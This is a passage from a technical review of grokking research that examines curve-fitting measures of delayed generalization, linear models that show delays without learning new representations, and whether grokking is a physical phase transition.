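Here *t* is time in epochs, on a linear scale. Erf is the error function, which climbs from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. The margin model above produces exactly this shape of curve. *a* and *b* set the curve's height. Both are ½ if accuracy goes from 0 to 100%. If accuracy starts from 50%, as in a task with two possible answers, *a* is ¼ and *b* is ¾. (The paper's general formula for *a* and *b* does not give these values, but its experiments use them.) τ is the epoch at which the curve is halfway up, and *s* describes how compressed the curve is in time. The rise from 10% to 90% of the way up takes about 1.8/*s* epochs.

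The fit gives a measure of the delay and two measures of sharpness:

relative gap = (τ_test − τ_train) / τ_train

relative sharpness = s_test / s_train

absolute sharpness = 2a · s_test / √π

Absolute sharpness is the steepest slope of the test curve, in accuracy per epoch. It doubles if a different learning rate makes everything happen twice as fast. The relative gap and relative sharpness would stay the same, which makes them better for comparing tasks. Fitting a whole curve is also less sensitive to noise than finding when accuracy crosses a threshold, and a bad fit shows that the assumed shape is wrong.

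In a hypothetical run, the training curve is halfway up at epoch 500 with *s* = 0.01, and the test curve is halfway up at epoch 10,000 with *s* = 0.001. The middle part of the rise takes about 180 epochs for training accuracy and 1,800 for test accuracy. The relative gap is 19. The relative sharpness is 0.1, which means test accuracy rises ten times more slowly than training accuracy. On a logarithmic epoch axis, the test curve would still look twice as steep, because its midpoint comes twenty times later.

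The paper applied these measures in two settings. The first was a linear student-teacher model, which is simple enough to solve with equations. In this model, the gap grows as the number of training examples approaches the number of inputs. The second was a two-layer network learning the parity of a string of bits, where the experimenters lengthened the gap by adding random bits irrelevant to the answer. In both settings, relative and absolute sharpness fell as the relative gap grew.

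The paper offers a tentative explanation for each setting. In the linear model, loss falls roughly exponentially late in training, so it changes more slowly as training continues, and accuracy follows it. In the parity network, a fast process that fits the data may compete with a slower one that favours simple solutions. With many irrelevant bits, the slower process would control the final improvement. The second explanation can't apply to the linear model, which has no penalty on complexity, and the paper did not test it directly on the parity network.

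This trend is the opposite of what one would expect if a long delay were a sign of a sudden change. But the evidence comes from only two settings, neither of which is a transformer learning modular arithmetic. Each has only one way of changing the gap, and other ways might produce a different relation. In the linear model, the S shape is partly due to the choice of accuracy threshold. An example counted as correct only if its squared error was below 10⁻¹⁰, which is small enough to delay the rise in training accuracy and give it the same shape as the rise in test accuracy.

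The error function is symmetrical, so it can't represent a fast start followed by a long, slow approach to 100%. It fits best near the middle of the rise, so studying the first signs of generalization, or the last few percentage points, requires other measures. The method also works less well when training accuracy jumps almost immediately, because that leaves little curve to fit. This is a problem for grokking, where training accuracy often finishes rising within a small fraction of the run. For the division run, the rounded times suggest a relative sharpness of around one thousandth, but only if both curves had roughly the assumed shape.

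### What a study should report

A study of grokking should plot accuracy on both linear and logarithmic time axes, and report how many training steps accuracy takes to go from 10% to 90% of its rise. It should also report how often it measured accuracy, because a rise that happens entirely between two measurements looks instantaneous however long it took. Training and test loss should be plotted alongside accuracy, ideally with a bounded measure such as the Brier score, which a few confidently wrong answers can't dominate.

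Studies also need to state their rule for deciding when a network has generalized. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studied networks trained on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. At a high learning rate, test accuracy crossed 98% between 80 and 87 times per run. One run first crossed 98% at step 900 but did not stay above it for three measurements in a row until step 11,900. Counting the first crossing would treat a brief spike as the transition and make generalization appear 13 times faster.

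Finally, a study should repeat each setting with several seeds and show the runs separately. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, reran ten settings of a small network on modular arithmetic with five seeds each. The time to 95% test accuracy typically varied by about 8% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), and by 18% in a setting where the network barely grokked. Ootani's ten runs of the tiny transformer varied much more, with transitions anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760. Averaging those runs would make ten abrupt rises look like one gradual rise. Aligning the curves at their midpoints before averaging would avoid this.

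In settings where only some runs grok, whether a given run generalizes can depend on chance. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters how the computer rounds its sums, 49 of 300 seeds switched between generalizing and failing. The total number of successes was similar, at 74 in one condition and 81 in the other. Studies of such settings should therefore report both the share of runs that generalized and how quickly those runs did so.

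## Delayed jumps without a change of representation

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights, but the model has no internal layer that could learn a new representation of the inputs. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found that a linear model can still show a long delay and then a late rise in test accuracy, so neither requires a new representation. Their model is simple enough that equations describe its learning curves.

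### A linear student and teacher

In this model, a student learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is a fixed list of *d* random weights, *T*. Each example is a list of *d* random numbers, *x*, and the correct answer is *T*·*x*, the sum of these numbers after each has been multiplied by its weight. The student starts with random weights of its own, *S*, and trains on *N* examples. Its error on any example is *D*·*x*, where

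D = S − T

The training loss is the average squared error over the *N* training examples. The test loss is the average over all possible inputs.

Both losses measure the size of the same vector, *D*, but they weight its directions differently. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. Then

training loss = DᵀΣD

test loss = DᵀD

New inputs vary equally in every direction (their covariance matrix is the identity), so every part of *D* contributes equally to the test loss. The training inputs are a finite sample, and by chance they vary widely in some directions and barely in others. An error in a direction where they barely vary adds almost nothing to the training loss but contributes fully to the test loss.

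Gradient descent with learning rate η changes *D* by −2ηΣ*D* at each step. Suppose the training inputs have variance ν along one of Σ's principal directions. The part of *D* in that direction then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2ηνt), where *t* is the number of steps. The student corrects its errors quickly where ν is large and slowly where it is small. Squaring these parts and averaging over all directions gives both losses, with the starting test loss scaled to 1:

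training loss ≈ average of ν · e^(−4ηνt)

test loss ≈ average of e^(−4ηνt)

The smallest ν depends on λ = *d*/*N*, the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. (In the forecasting law above, λ stood for weight decay.) When *d* and *N* are large and λ is below 1, the variances lie between (1 − √λ)² and (1 + √λ)², a standard result about random matrices. With ten examples per input, λ is 0.1 and the variances range from about 0.47 to 1.73. With λ = 0.9, they range from about 0.0026 to 3.8, so the student corrects some errors more than a thousand times as slowly as others.

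Late in training, only the slowest directions still matter. Their ν is close to (1 − √λ)², so

test loss ≈ training loss × (1 − √λ)^(−2)

This factor is about 2 for λ = 0.1 and about 380 for λ = 0.9. Both losses now fall at the same exponential rate, so they form parallel lines on a logarithmic loss scale, and the test loss reaches any given level later. The vertical distance between the lines is 2 log(1/(1 − √λ)), and their slope is 4η(1 − √λ)² per step. Dividing the distance by the slope gives the delay:

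delay ≈ log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

With η = 0.01, this comes to about 41 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 56,000 steps for λ = 0.9. The delay grows without limit as λ approaches 1. If λ is above 1, there are more input dimensions than examples, so the training inputs don't vary in some directions. Without weight decay, the student's errors in those directions never shrink. At λ = 1.5, the test loss stops falling at a third of its starting value.

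### What happens at the accuracy threshold

The student outputs a number rather than choosing from a list of answers, so accuracy requires a rule for when a number is close enough. Levi and colleagues use a rule from *Omnigrok*, which counts an answer as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff, ε. The errors follow a bell curve whose variance equals the loss, *L*, so for both training and test data

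accuracy = Erf(√(ε / (2L)))

Accuracy is about 8% when the loss is 100 times ε, and 95% when the loss has fallen to a quarter of ε. Accuracy gives no information about the student beyond what the loss gives.

Crossing this threshold has no effect on the model, because ε does not appear in the training equation. *D* shrinks by the same rule before, during and after the rise in accuracy. Choosing a different ε after the run would change the time of "grokking" without changing any weights. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artefact of how they define accuracy and does not reflect a transition from memorization to understanding.

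The equations also show how gradual the rise is. For one of the paper's experiments (λ = 0.9, η = 0.01, ε = 0.001), its more detailed late-time formulas predict that training accuracy reaches 95% at about step 2,400, when test accuracy is about 17%. They predict that test accuracy reaches 95% at about step 23,000, a delay of about 20,000 steps. The short formula gives 56,000 because it holds only in the limit of very small ε.

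In the same run, test accuracy reaches 10% around step 800 and 90% around step 20,500. The climb takes about as long as the delay, so it would look like a jump only on a suitable axis. A smaller ε would make the climb start later and look steeper on a logarithmic axis, but the climb would also take more steps. This model reproduces the delay much better than it reproduces a sudden improvement, which fits the earlier finding that, in a linear student-teacher model, sharpness falls as the gap grows.

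### Delays that don't depend on the cutoff

The accuracy rule behind the linear result is unusual because the experimenter must choose ε, whereas in modular arithmetic the highest-scoring answer is either right or wrong. Two later papers make it difficult to dismiss the linear result as a product of that rule.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that a linear model can have a long delay in the loss itself. They study ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) with more weights than training examples, so the examples determine the weights only in some directions. Gradient descent soon fits the training set, but the random starting values remain in the other directions and spoil the predictions on new inputs until weight decay has slowly shrunk them.

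One of their settings had 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Their bounds imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth raises the 12,000 to 120,000 and hardly changes the 1,500. Liu and colleagues found the same inverse relation between weight decay and delay in networks, but here it is proved.

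The proof covers any model that learns only how to weight a fixed set of features of its inputs, provided those features can express the correct rule. The features can be non-linear. Xu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on 100 examples. They kept the hidden layer at its random starting weights and trained only the output weights, so the network could not change its representation. Its test loss showed the same late fall. This setup is closer to the usual experiments than a plain linear model is.

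In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) turned to ordinary classification, where an answer is correct if the point lies on the right side of a boundary. Their examples form two clouds that differ along one axis and vary at random in every other direction. In the main experiment, the standard deviation of this noise was 2.5 times the distance between the clouds' centres.

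A linear classifier can sort the training points by the useful axis, which also works on new points. It can also use accidental patterns in the noise, which don't recur in new points. In large datasets with more than one noisy direction for every two examples, the noise alone is enough to sort the whole training set, and the classifier never generalizes perfectly. With fewer noisy directions, the weights on the noise eventually stop growing, while the weight on the useful axis keeps growing with the logarithm of training time, so the useful axis comes to dominate the classification.

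Grokking appears just below this limit of one direction per two examples, where the weights on the noise become large before they stop growing and the weight on the useful axis takes a long time to catch up. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of the useful contribution to the standard deviation of the noise contribution. It is 84% when this ratio is one and 97.7% when it is two.

This classifier computes a weighted sum of the same inputs throughout, while the relative sizes of the weights change. The change is therefore a refinement in the sense used here, even though the classifier treats new points very differently before and after. It could also be described as a passage from memorizing to generalizing, because the classifier first relies on quirks of the training set and later on the real difference between the clouds.

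### Irrelevant inputs and Gaussian processes

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Their linear experiment had one useful input, *x*, and three spurious ones computed from it: *x*², *x*³ and sin(100*x*). The model trained on only two points to predict the sign of *x*. It classified both correctly after about 20 epochs, but its test accuracy caught up with its training accuracy only after about 2,000, and did not reach 100% in every run.

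To get this result, Miller and colleagues set the starting weight of the useful input to 0.0005 and that of each spurious input to 0.9, and they acknowledge that grokking needed "a very specific set of circumstances". Without weight decay, the model did not grok in a million epochs. The experiment proves that such a delay is possible in linear regression, but gives no reason to expect it in practice. The results of Levi and colleagues give more reason to expect it, because their student starts from ordinary random weights.

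A Gaussian process predicts the answer for a new point from the answers for similar training points. A formula called a kernel measures how similar two points are, and its length scales determine how much a difference in each input counts. Training adjusts these length scales. In one experiment, the task was to predict the parity of three bits hidden among 37 inputs of random noise. The process fitted the training data first and improved on the test data later. When Miller and colleagues removed the part of the objective that penalizes complexity, the late improvement disappeared.

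This experiment shows that grokking doesn't require a neural network, but not that it can occur with a fixed representation. During training, the length scales of the 37 useless inputs grew until differences in those inputs barely affected the predictions, while the length scales of the three useful bits shrank. The model had learned which inputs to ignore, a simple form of feature learning. Only the linear models and the network with a frozen hidden layer rule out a change of representation by design.

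Miller and colleagues propose one mechanism for all their cases. Training easily finds complicated solutions that fit the data, and a penalty on complexity then slowly moves the model towards a simpler solution that generalizes. A Gaussian process with only two adjustable settings, trained on a noisy sine wave, supports this. Of the three starting points tested, it grokked only from the one where it already fitted the data in a complicated way. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be the only mechanism. The basic model of Levi and colleagues and the classifier of Beck and colleagues both have a delay without any penalty on complexity.

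Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay deliberately, by adding up to 40 random bits to the inputs of a small network learning six arithmetic operations modulo 7. The delay between training and test accuracy grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. This is consistent with the linear student-teacher model, where every additional input raises λ unless the training set grows too. But the small network could change its features, so the similarity doesn't establish that the two results have the same cause.

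### Differences between training and test data

In the linear student-teacher model, the delay exists because the inputs in a finite training set vary differently from the test inputs. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) attribute grokking more generally to distribution shift, a difference between the statistical make-up of the training and test data. They argue that small training sets lead to grokking because they produce such a shift, and that large starting weights and strong regularization only amplify the effect.

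To test this, they built an artificial dataset with four classes of two subclasses each, and made some subclasses rare in the training set. A training set of 2,000 examples might contain 84 from each rare subclass and 416 from each of the others. Test accuracy stayed on a plateau when they removed the rare subclasses completely, but the network generalized late when they restored 20% of the usual share and kept the total number of examples the same. With shares of 1% or 5%, the network generalized late even in training sets of 4,000 and 5,000 examples, although grokking had faded as balanced training sets grew.

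A plausible explanation is that a few rare examples have little effect on training accuracy but contain the only information about a large part of the test set. In a second dataset, the subclasses of each class lay close together, and networks generalized late even when the training data contained no examples of some subclasses. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the missing subclasses and the ones that remained.

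The experiments don't show that a distribution shift is enough to cause grokking. Every network started with weights eight times the normal size, and the paper reports no runs with normal weights. *Omnigrok* had already shown that oversized weights can produce a delay when training data are scarce. The sampling did affect whether and when the networks generalized, since the compared runs all started with equally oversized weights.

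The claim is also too broad. If a small random sample counts as a distribution shift, then every finite training set has one, and it is hard to think of a case of grokking that could count against the account. In modular arithmetic, the training and test pairs are drawn at random from the same table, so there is a distribution shift only in this broad sense. The account then adds little to Power and colleagues' earlier finding that scarce data lengthen the delay.

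A cleaner test keeps the trained model the same and changes only the test set. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) does this with a linear classifier that separates two classes of points in a square ten units wide. On test points from the whole square, its accuracy reached nearly 100% within about 100 epochs. On test points within 0.01 units of the true boundary, accuracy first rose, then fell, and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs.

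The delay comes from the training points closest to the boundary, called support vectors. The classifier soon finds roughly the right angle for its boundary. Later in training, the boundary depends almost entirely on the support vectors, and if one class has more of them than the other, the boundary shifts to one side. This offset equals the classifier's bias (a constant added to its output) divided by the size of its weights. The bias settles at a fixed value, and the weights grow only with the logarithm of training time, so the offset takes an extremely long time to disappear. When each class had 350 support vectors, there was no such delay.

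An offset of 0.01 puts half of the near-boundary test points on the wrong side, but only about 0.14% of points from the whole square. The same classifier can thus appear to generalize at once or a thousand times later, depending on the test examples. Vedantam and colleagues say that they did not observe grokking "in its usual form". In modular arithmetic, nobody selects the test pairs for difficulty, so this explanation does not carry over directly.

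### How far the result carries over to modular arithmetic

Linear models can show a delay without learning a new representation, but this does not imply that modular arithmetic works the same way.

The simplest linear model clearly doesn't match the division run of Power and colleagues. From the equation for *D*, the test loss changes at each step by

−4η × training loss

The training loss is never negative, so the test loss can only fall. It falls slowly once the training loss is small, which also explains the delay. But in the division run, the test loss rose for a long time before it improved, so it was not just lagging behind the training loss as both fell.

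This rise and fall in test loss doesn't establish a change of representation either, because it also occurs in the classifier of Beck and colleagues, whose features are fixed. The classifier's test loss rises at first because its growing weights on the noise make it more and more confident in wrong answers. The shape of the test loss can therefore rule out a particular linear model, but it can't show that a network has learned new features.

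The stronger reason to treat modular arithmetic differently is that a linear model that receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols could never fill in the whole addition table, however long it trained. Such a model can only add a score for the first symbol to a score for the second, which is not enough even for addition modulo 2. Take the model's score for the answer 0 minus its score for the answer 1. This difference must be positive for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, and negative for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. But the first two pairs contain the same symbols in the same positions as the last two, so the two positive differences would have to add up to the same total as the two negative ones, which is impossible. A similar argument applies to every larger modulus.

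A network that adds correctly modulo 113 must therefore contain non-linear features that combine the two numbers. The models in the earlier experiments either received all the features they needed or, like the frozen network, had them from the start. The transformer starts with random encodings and layers. Training has to build the features unless these encodings and layers happen to contain ones good enough for the whole table.

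The linear results leave open whether training builds the useful features during the delay or earlier. If they already exist in weak form when the network fits its training set, the delay would resemble the one in Beck and colleagues' classifier, where a useful contribution slowly outgrows a misleading one. One could test this by freezing everything except the output weights at that point and continuing to train. If the network still generalized, the features it needed would already have been there.

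## Whether grokking is a phase transition in the physical sense

Many papers call the late rise in test accuracy a phase transition. In physics, the term describes how a system's settled state depends on its conditions, not how fast it changes over time.

### What physicists require

Suppose an experimenter uses a piston to slowly raise the pressure on steam held at 100 °C. At about one atmosphere, the steam condenses and its density rises roughly 1,600-fold. Pressure is the control parameter, the condition the experimenter sets. Density is the order parameter, whose value distinguishes one phase from the other. Because density jumps, this is a first-order transition. Vapour and liquid can also coexist at the transition pressure. If the experimenter controls the volume instead, droplets form and the share of liquid grows gradually as the piston moves in.

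At water's critical temperature, about 374 °C, the jump in density disappears. Density then rises continuously with pressure, but at one particular pressure its rate of change is infinite. This is called a continuous transition. At higher temperatures, density may still rise steeply over a narrow range of pressures, but its rate of change stays finite. This is a smooth crossover, with no boundary between two phases.

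Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that in finite systems, measured quantities typically change smoothly with the control parameter. A cylinder of steam contains so many molecules that the difference between finite and infinite doesn't matter, but it does matter for a small network. Researchers therefore compare systems of increasing size. Near a phase transition, the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows, while in a crossover it stops getting sharper once the system reaches a certain size.

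### Data fraction and training time

The experimenter holds the pressure fixed while the water settles. For a network, comparable conditions include the fraction of the table used for training, the weight decay and the amount of noise in training. Training time is not one of these conditions, because it measures how far the network has settled. Steam cooled slightly below its boiling point can stay vapour for a while before it condenses, and the delay depends on how droplets form as well as on where the boundary between vapour and liquid lies.

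A transition in data fraction and a sudden change during training are therefore separate claims. There could be a sharp transition in data fraction without sudden learning if every network trained on more than 40% of the table eventually generalized and none trained on less did, but each success took hundreds of thousands of steps of slow improvement. Conversely, networks could learn suddenly without such a transition if all successful networks improved abruptly, but the share that succeeded rose gradually from none to all as the data fraction went from 20% to 80%, for small and large tables alike.

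### The first-order theory

Rubin and colleagues train networks using gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise until the distribution of the weights stops changing. Their theory predicts this final distribution from the amount of noise, the number of training examples and the number of hidden neurons.

Their first network has one hidden layer and learns from a teacher whose answers depend on a single direction in the input. The answers have a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter, Φ, is the overlap between one hidden neuron's weights and the teacher's direction. The probability of finding a neuron with a given overlap has the form

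p(Φ) ∝ e^(−d·S(Φ))

where *d* is the number of inputs and *S* is a function that does not grow with *d*. Neurons are most likely to sit where *S* is lowest. With few examples or much noise, the deepest minimum is at Φ = 0, where a neuron ignores the teacher's direction. With more examples or less noise, minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally deep, and this is the transition. It sharpens with *d* because *d* multiplies *S* in the exponent. Other things being equal, a difference of 0.01 in depth makes one minimum about 4.5 times as likely as another when *d* is 150, and about 3 million times as likely when *d* is 1,500.

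A single combination of settings acts as the control parameter:

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

Here *n* is the number of examples, *N* the number of hidden neurons, σ² the strength of the noise and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. For the cubic part that Rubin and colleagues used, the theory predicts a transition at *u* ≈ 30.2, which corresponds to σ² ≈ 0.18 with their 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons. They trained ensembles of 200 networks and found that the networks began to learn the cubic part near that noise level. The onset was sharper when they scaled up the whole setup.

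Just past the transition, only some neurons align with the teacher, much as droplets form in a vapour. Each neuron that aligns reduces the network's error, which weakens the push on the rest to align. Aligned and unaligned neurons therefore coexist over a range of noise levels. With still more data or less noise, nearly all the neurons align.

Because of this coexistence, performance changes less abruptly than the term "first-order" suggests. Rubin and colleagues studied addition modulo 401 in a two-layer network, tracking the strength of a periodic wave in each neuron's weights. According to their equations, the mixed phase begins when the noise falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the prediction error falls by 30% in between. When a neuron switches, its wave strength jumps, but the network's error changes gradually, like the share of vapour in the cylinder.

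The theory supports fundamentality more directly than it supports a sudden rise in accuracy, because aligned neurons represent something that neurons at Φ = 0 do not. Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network with fixed random features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. Their networks began to learn it with 3,000, though they note that proving such a reduction in the number of examples needs further work.

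However, the theory leaves out much of what makes grokking unusual. To make the equations solvable, it replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. For modular addition, this means the training set is the whole addition table. Rubin and colleagues report in an appendix that the change in features also occurs with finite datasets that have such a gap. But the theory describes only settled networks, so it can't predict how long settling takes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes the minima as exchanging stability "as regularization strength or training time increases", which groups the two together even though only regularization strength is a control parameter.

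A phase transition need not involve learning new features either. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solved two models of grokking exactly and derived critical exponents, which describe how quantities change near the transition. Rubin and colleagues class this work among studies with a single trainable layer, where it is hard to say what learning a representation would mean.

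### A test with larger and larger primes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for a transition in the transformers and arithmetic tasks commonly used to study grokking. They measured system size by the prime *p*, because increasing *p* enlarges the addition table while the architecture and optimizer stay fixed. Widening the network would also have changed the system's size, but it would have changed the model too. The control parameter is *f*, the fraction of the table used for training.

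For the order parameter, they recorded the activations just before the output layer on held-out pairs and measured how much these vary in each direction. Their observable is

m = ln(variance in the five leading directions / variance in all the others)

*m* is 0 if the five leading directions hold half the variance, and about 4.6 if they hold 99%. A high value means the network's representation is concentrated in a few directions. Bi and colleagues averaged *m* over the last 1,000 steps of logged training, so the test measures the state networks end up in, not how suddenly they reach it.

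They trained 50 networks with different seeds at every combination of *p* and *f*, first in a broad sweep and then in a finer one near the suspected boundary. The change in *m* with *f* was gradual for small primes and steeper for larger ones. This would happen near a phase transition, but also in a crossover that stops sharpening only at primes larger than those they tested.

The next check used a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool for locating phase boundaries:

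U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets mean averages over the 50 seeds. *U* depends on the shape of the distribution of *m* across seeds, not on the units of *m*. At a true boundary, this shape should be the same for every system size, so curves of *U* against *f* for different primes *p* should cross at one value of *f*. The main cluster of crossings was near 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.42 in the second, with no significant drift as *p* increased.

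To test for a smooth crossover, Bi and colleagues measured how strongly *m* varied between seeds and took the peak of this variation for each prime. The peak should keep growing as a power of *p* in a transition, but level off in a crossover. They fitted both kinds of curve and compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves had two parameters, so the penalty favoured neither. The power law scored better in both sweeps.

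| Measurement on addition | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing point | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage of the power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest *U*, extrapolated to infinite *p* | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

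The last row is for a separate test of whether the transition is first-order or continuous. A clearly negative minimum of *U* at large sizes suggests a first-order transition. The first sweep suggested a continuous transition, but the second produced negative minima for its two largest primes. A first-order transition should also split the seeds near the boundary into two groups, one with concentrated representations and one without, but Bi and colleagues found only one group at every setting they examined. Because *U* contains a fourth power, a few seeds with extreme values can make it negative even without a first-order transition. Bi and colleagues therefore claim a transition but leave its order unresolved.

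Subtraction and multiplication also showed crossings, and the power law again had the better AIC, by 9.2 for subtraction and 8.7 for multiplication. Attempts to measure critical exponents failed because estimates of the same exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on the primes used.

This is the most direct evidence so far for a phase transition on the standard task, because Bi and colleagues say in advance what would have counted against it. But the case against a crossover is weaker than the AIC values suggest, because the second comparison appears to use only six peaks, one per prime, and rules out only one simple curve that levels off. If the peaks stopped growing only beyond *p* = 397, they would look much the same over this range.

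The limit on training time is also a problem. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples each. At *f* = 0.4, that allows more than 10,000 passes through the training set for *p* = 53 but only about 325 for *p* = 397. Since networks take longer to generalize when data are scarce, some networks below the apparent boundary may have run out of time. Longer runs would show whether the boundary stays near 0.4. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) attempts a related test with weight decay as the control parameter, but it compares model sizes at only three weight decays, which it calls insufficient for a full finite-size analysis.

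### Waiting for noise to push the network over a barrier

A first-order transition might explain the delay. Near the boundary of such a transition, a system can be metastable, meaning that a barrier keeps it in its current state even though a better one is available. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a grokking network stays in a metastable state until the noise of training carries it over the barrier.

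They worked out the mechanism in a linear network with three layers of weights, 170 parameters and two features to learn. In such a network, weight decay penalizes the overall strength *s* of each feature in proportion to *s*^(2/3). When *s* is small, this penalty grows faster than the benefit of a better fit, which is proportional to *s*. The total loss must therefore rise before it can fall as the network learns a feature. With only two layers, the penalty is proportional to *s* and this barrier disappears.

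The noise comes from computing each training step on a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Smaller batches and higher learning rates make the weights fluctuate more, as a higher temperature does for molecules. The mean escape time τ then follows a law that chemists use for reaction rates:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE / T, with T ∝ η / B

ΔE is the height of the barrier, η is the learning rate and *B* is the batch size, so the logarithm of the escape time grows linearly with *B*/η. If the barrier makes escape take 100 times longer at a batch size of 64, it makes escape take 10,000 times longer at 128.

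The network learned both features in about 10 epochs when it started from ordinary random weights. Ersoy and Wiesner then trapped it by training it with weight decay strong enough that it lost one or both features, then reducing the weight decay. From a state with one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to recover the other. From a state with neither, it took more than 10,000 epochs and recovered them one at a time. With only 25 training examples, a trapped network's test error stayed above its training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply.

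They tested the escape law at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each. The logarithm of the escape time closely followed a straight line (R² = 0.991). They kept the batch size at 64, so they tested the predicted dependence on *B*/η only by varying the learning rate, and only in this linear network. They predict that grokking will proceed in at most as many stages as there are features, that the delay will be longer in deeper networks, and that the logarithm of the delay will grow with *B*/η. They have tested none of these predictions on standard grokking tasks. In preliminary work on non-linear networks, they studied the transitions that occur as weight decay changes, but not escape times.

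There are reasons to doubt that the mechanism carries over to transformers. The linear network was delayed only when the experimenters had trapped it, whereas transformers grok from ordinary starting weights. The slope of the line also implies a barrier of about 0.15, roughly 50 times the lowest barrier the experimenters calculated. They attribute the gap to the network's many other directions of movement, but in their formula that correction adds a constant to ln τ, which would shift the line without making it steeper.

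Evidence from modular addition also points the other way. Neel Nanda's networks grokked even though every step used the whole training set, which leaves no batch noise. In the forecasting law of Truong and colleagues, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which is much weaker than the exponential dependence. Training on a standard task at several batch sizes would check this with little compute.

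### Avalanches in the gradients

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) looks for signs of a critical point in the gradient, the list of numbers used to update each parameter during training. The method, adapted from a model of earthquakes, links the parameters in an artificial graph. Parameters with the largest 10% of gradient values pass part of their value to their neighbours, and neighbours pushed over the threshold for that top 10% do the same. The size of the avalanche is the total number of these events.

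Wang repeated this for networks with different numbers of parameters, *N*, and fitted

largest avalanche ∝ N^D

When *D* is 1, doubling the number of parameters doubles the largest avalanche. Random, unrelated gradient values give a *D* of 1, so any other value indicates that gradients in different parts of the network are related.

For transformers learning addition modulo 59, *D* fell from 1.12 ± 0.02 before grokking to 0.92 ± 0.02 afterwards, so doubling the network's size multiplied the size of the largest avalanche by about 2.17 before grokking and 1.89 after. Wang's *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that *D* instead rose from 0.90 to 1.20 in small networks learning XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has only four possible input pairs, and Wang used all of them for both training and testing, so this result concerns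 abrupt learning without delayed generalization.

Several controls support the measurement. *D* stayed above 1 in transformers that never grokked, fell similarly with a second prime, 47, and was about 1 for random gradients on five kinds of graph. To check that the probe doesn't create the effect, Wang computed avalanches on copies of the gradients, so that they could not influence training. This changed *D* by up to 0.14 on modular addition, which is sizeable compared with the total fall of 0.20, although Wang treats it as evidence that the result is stable.

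Wang interprets *D* = 1 as a critical point that the two tasks approach from opposite sides, but the measurements are not enough to establish this. *D* changes gradually, and it was already about 0.89 for modular addition at the moment of grokking. Larger and smaller networks also grok at very different epochs, and the crossing appears only after Wang rescales time so that every run groks at the same point. Most importantly, the horizontal axis is training time. Wang relates the result to self-organized criticality, in which a system drifts to a critical point without anyone tuning a control parameter. Even if that is right, it is a different claim from saying that there is a boundary in data fraction.

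### Grokking as slow relaxation

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival account, in which a network does not cross a phase boundary when it groks. The paper compares a memorizing network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. The molecules stay disordered and rearrange very slowly. In the analogy, training loss is energy and fitting the training set is rapid cooling. Once the loss is low, its gradients are tiny and the weights barely move, so the network takes a long time to reach a better arrangement even with no barrier to cross.

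Their evidence is a map of entropy, here the logarithm of the volume of parameter space that has a given training loss and test accuracy. They sampled it for a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67, with half the table as training data. The sampling method keeps pushing the network away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited, so it eventually reaches rare ones. For addition alone, this took 60 million updates and about 6,000 GPU hours.

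If grokking required crossing a barrier, parameter settings with intermediate test accuracy should occupy less volume than settings with low or high accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found no such dip in volume for *x* + *y* or *x*² + *y*, the two tasks that showed grokking. The most common test accuracy at each level of training loss, which is the network's equilibrium state, also changed continuously, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump. Ordinary training was far from this equilibrium, since at the same low training loss the typical setting generalized much better than the one training found.

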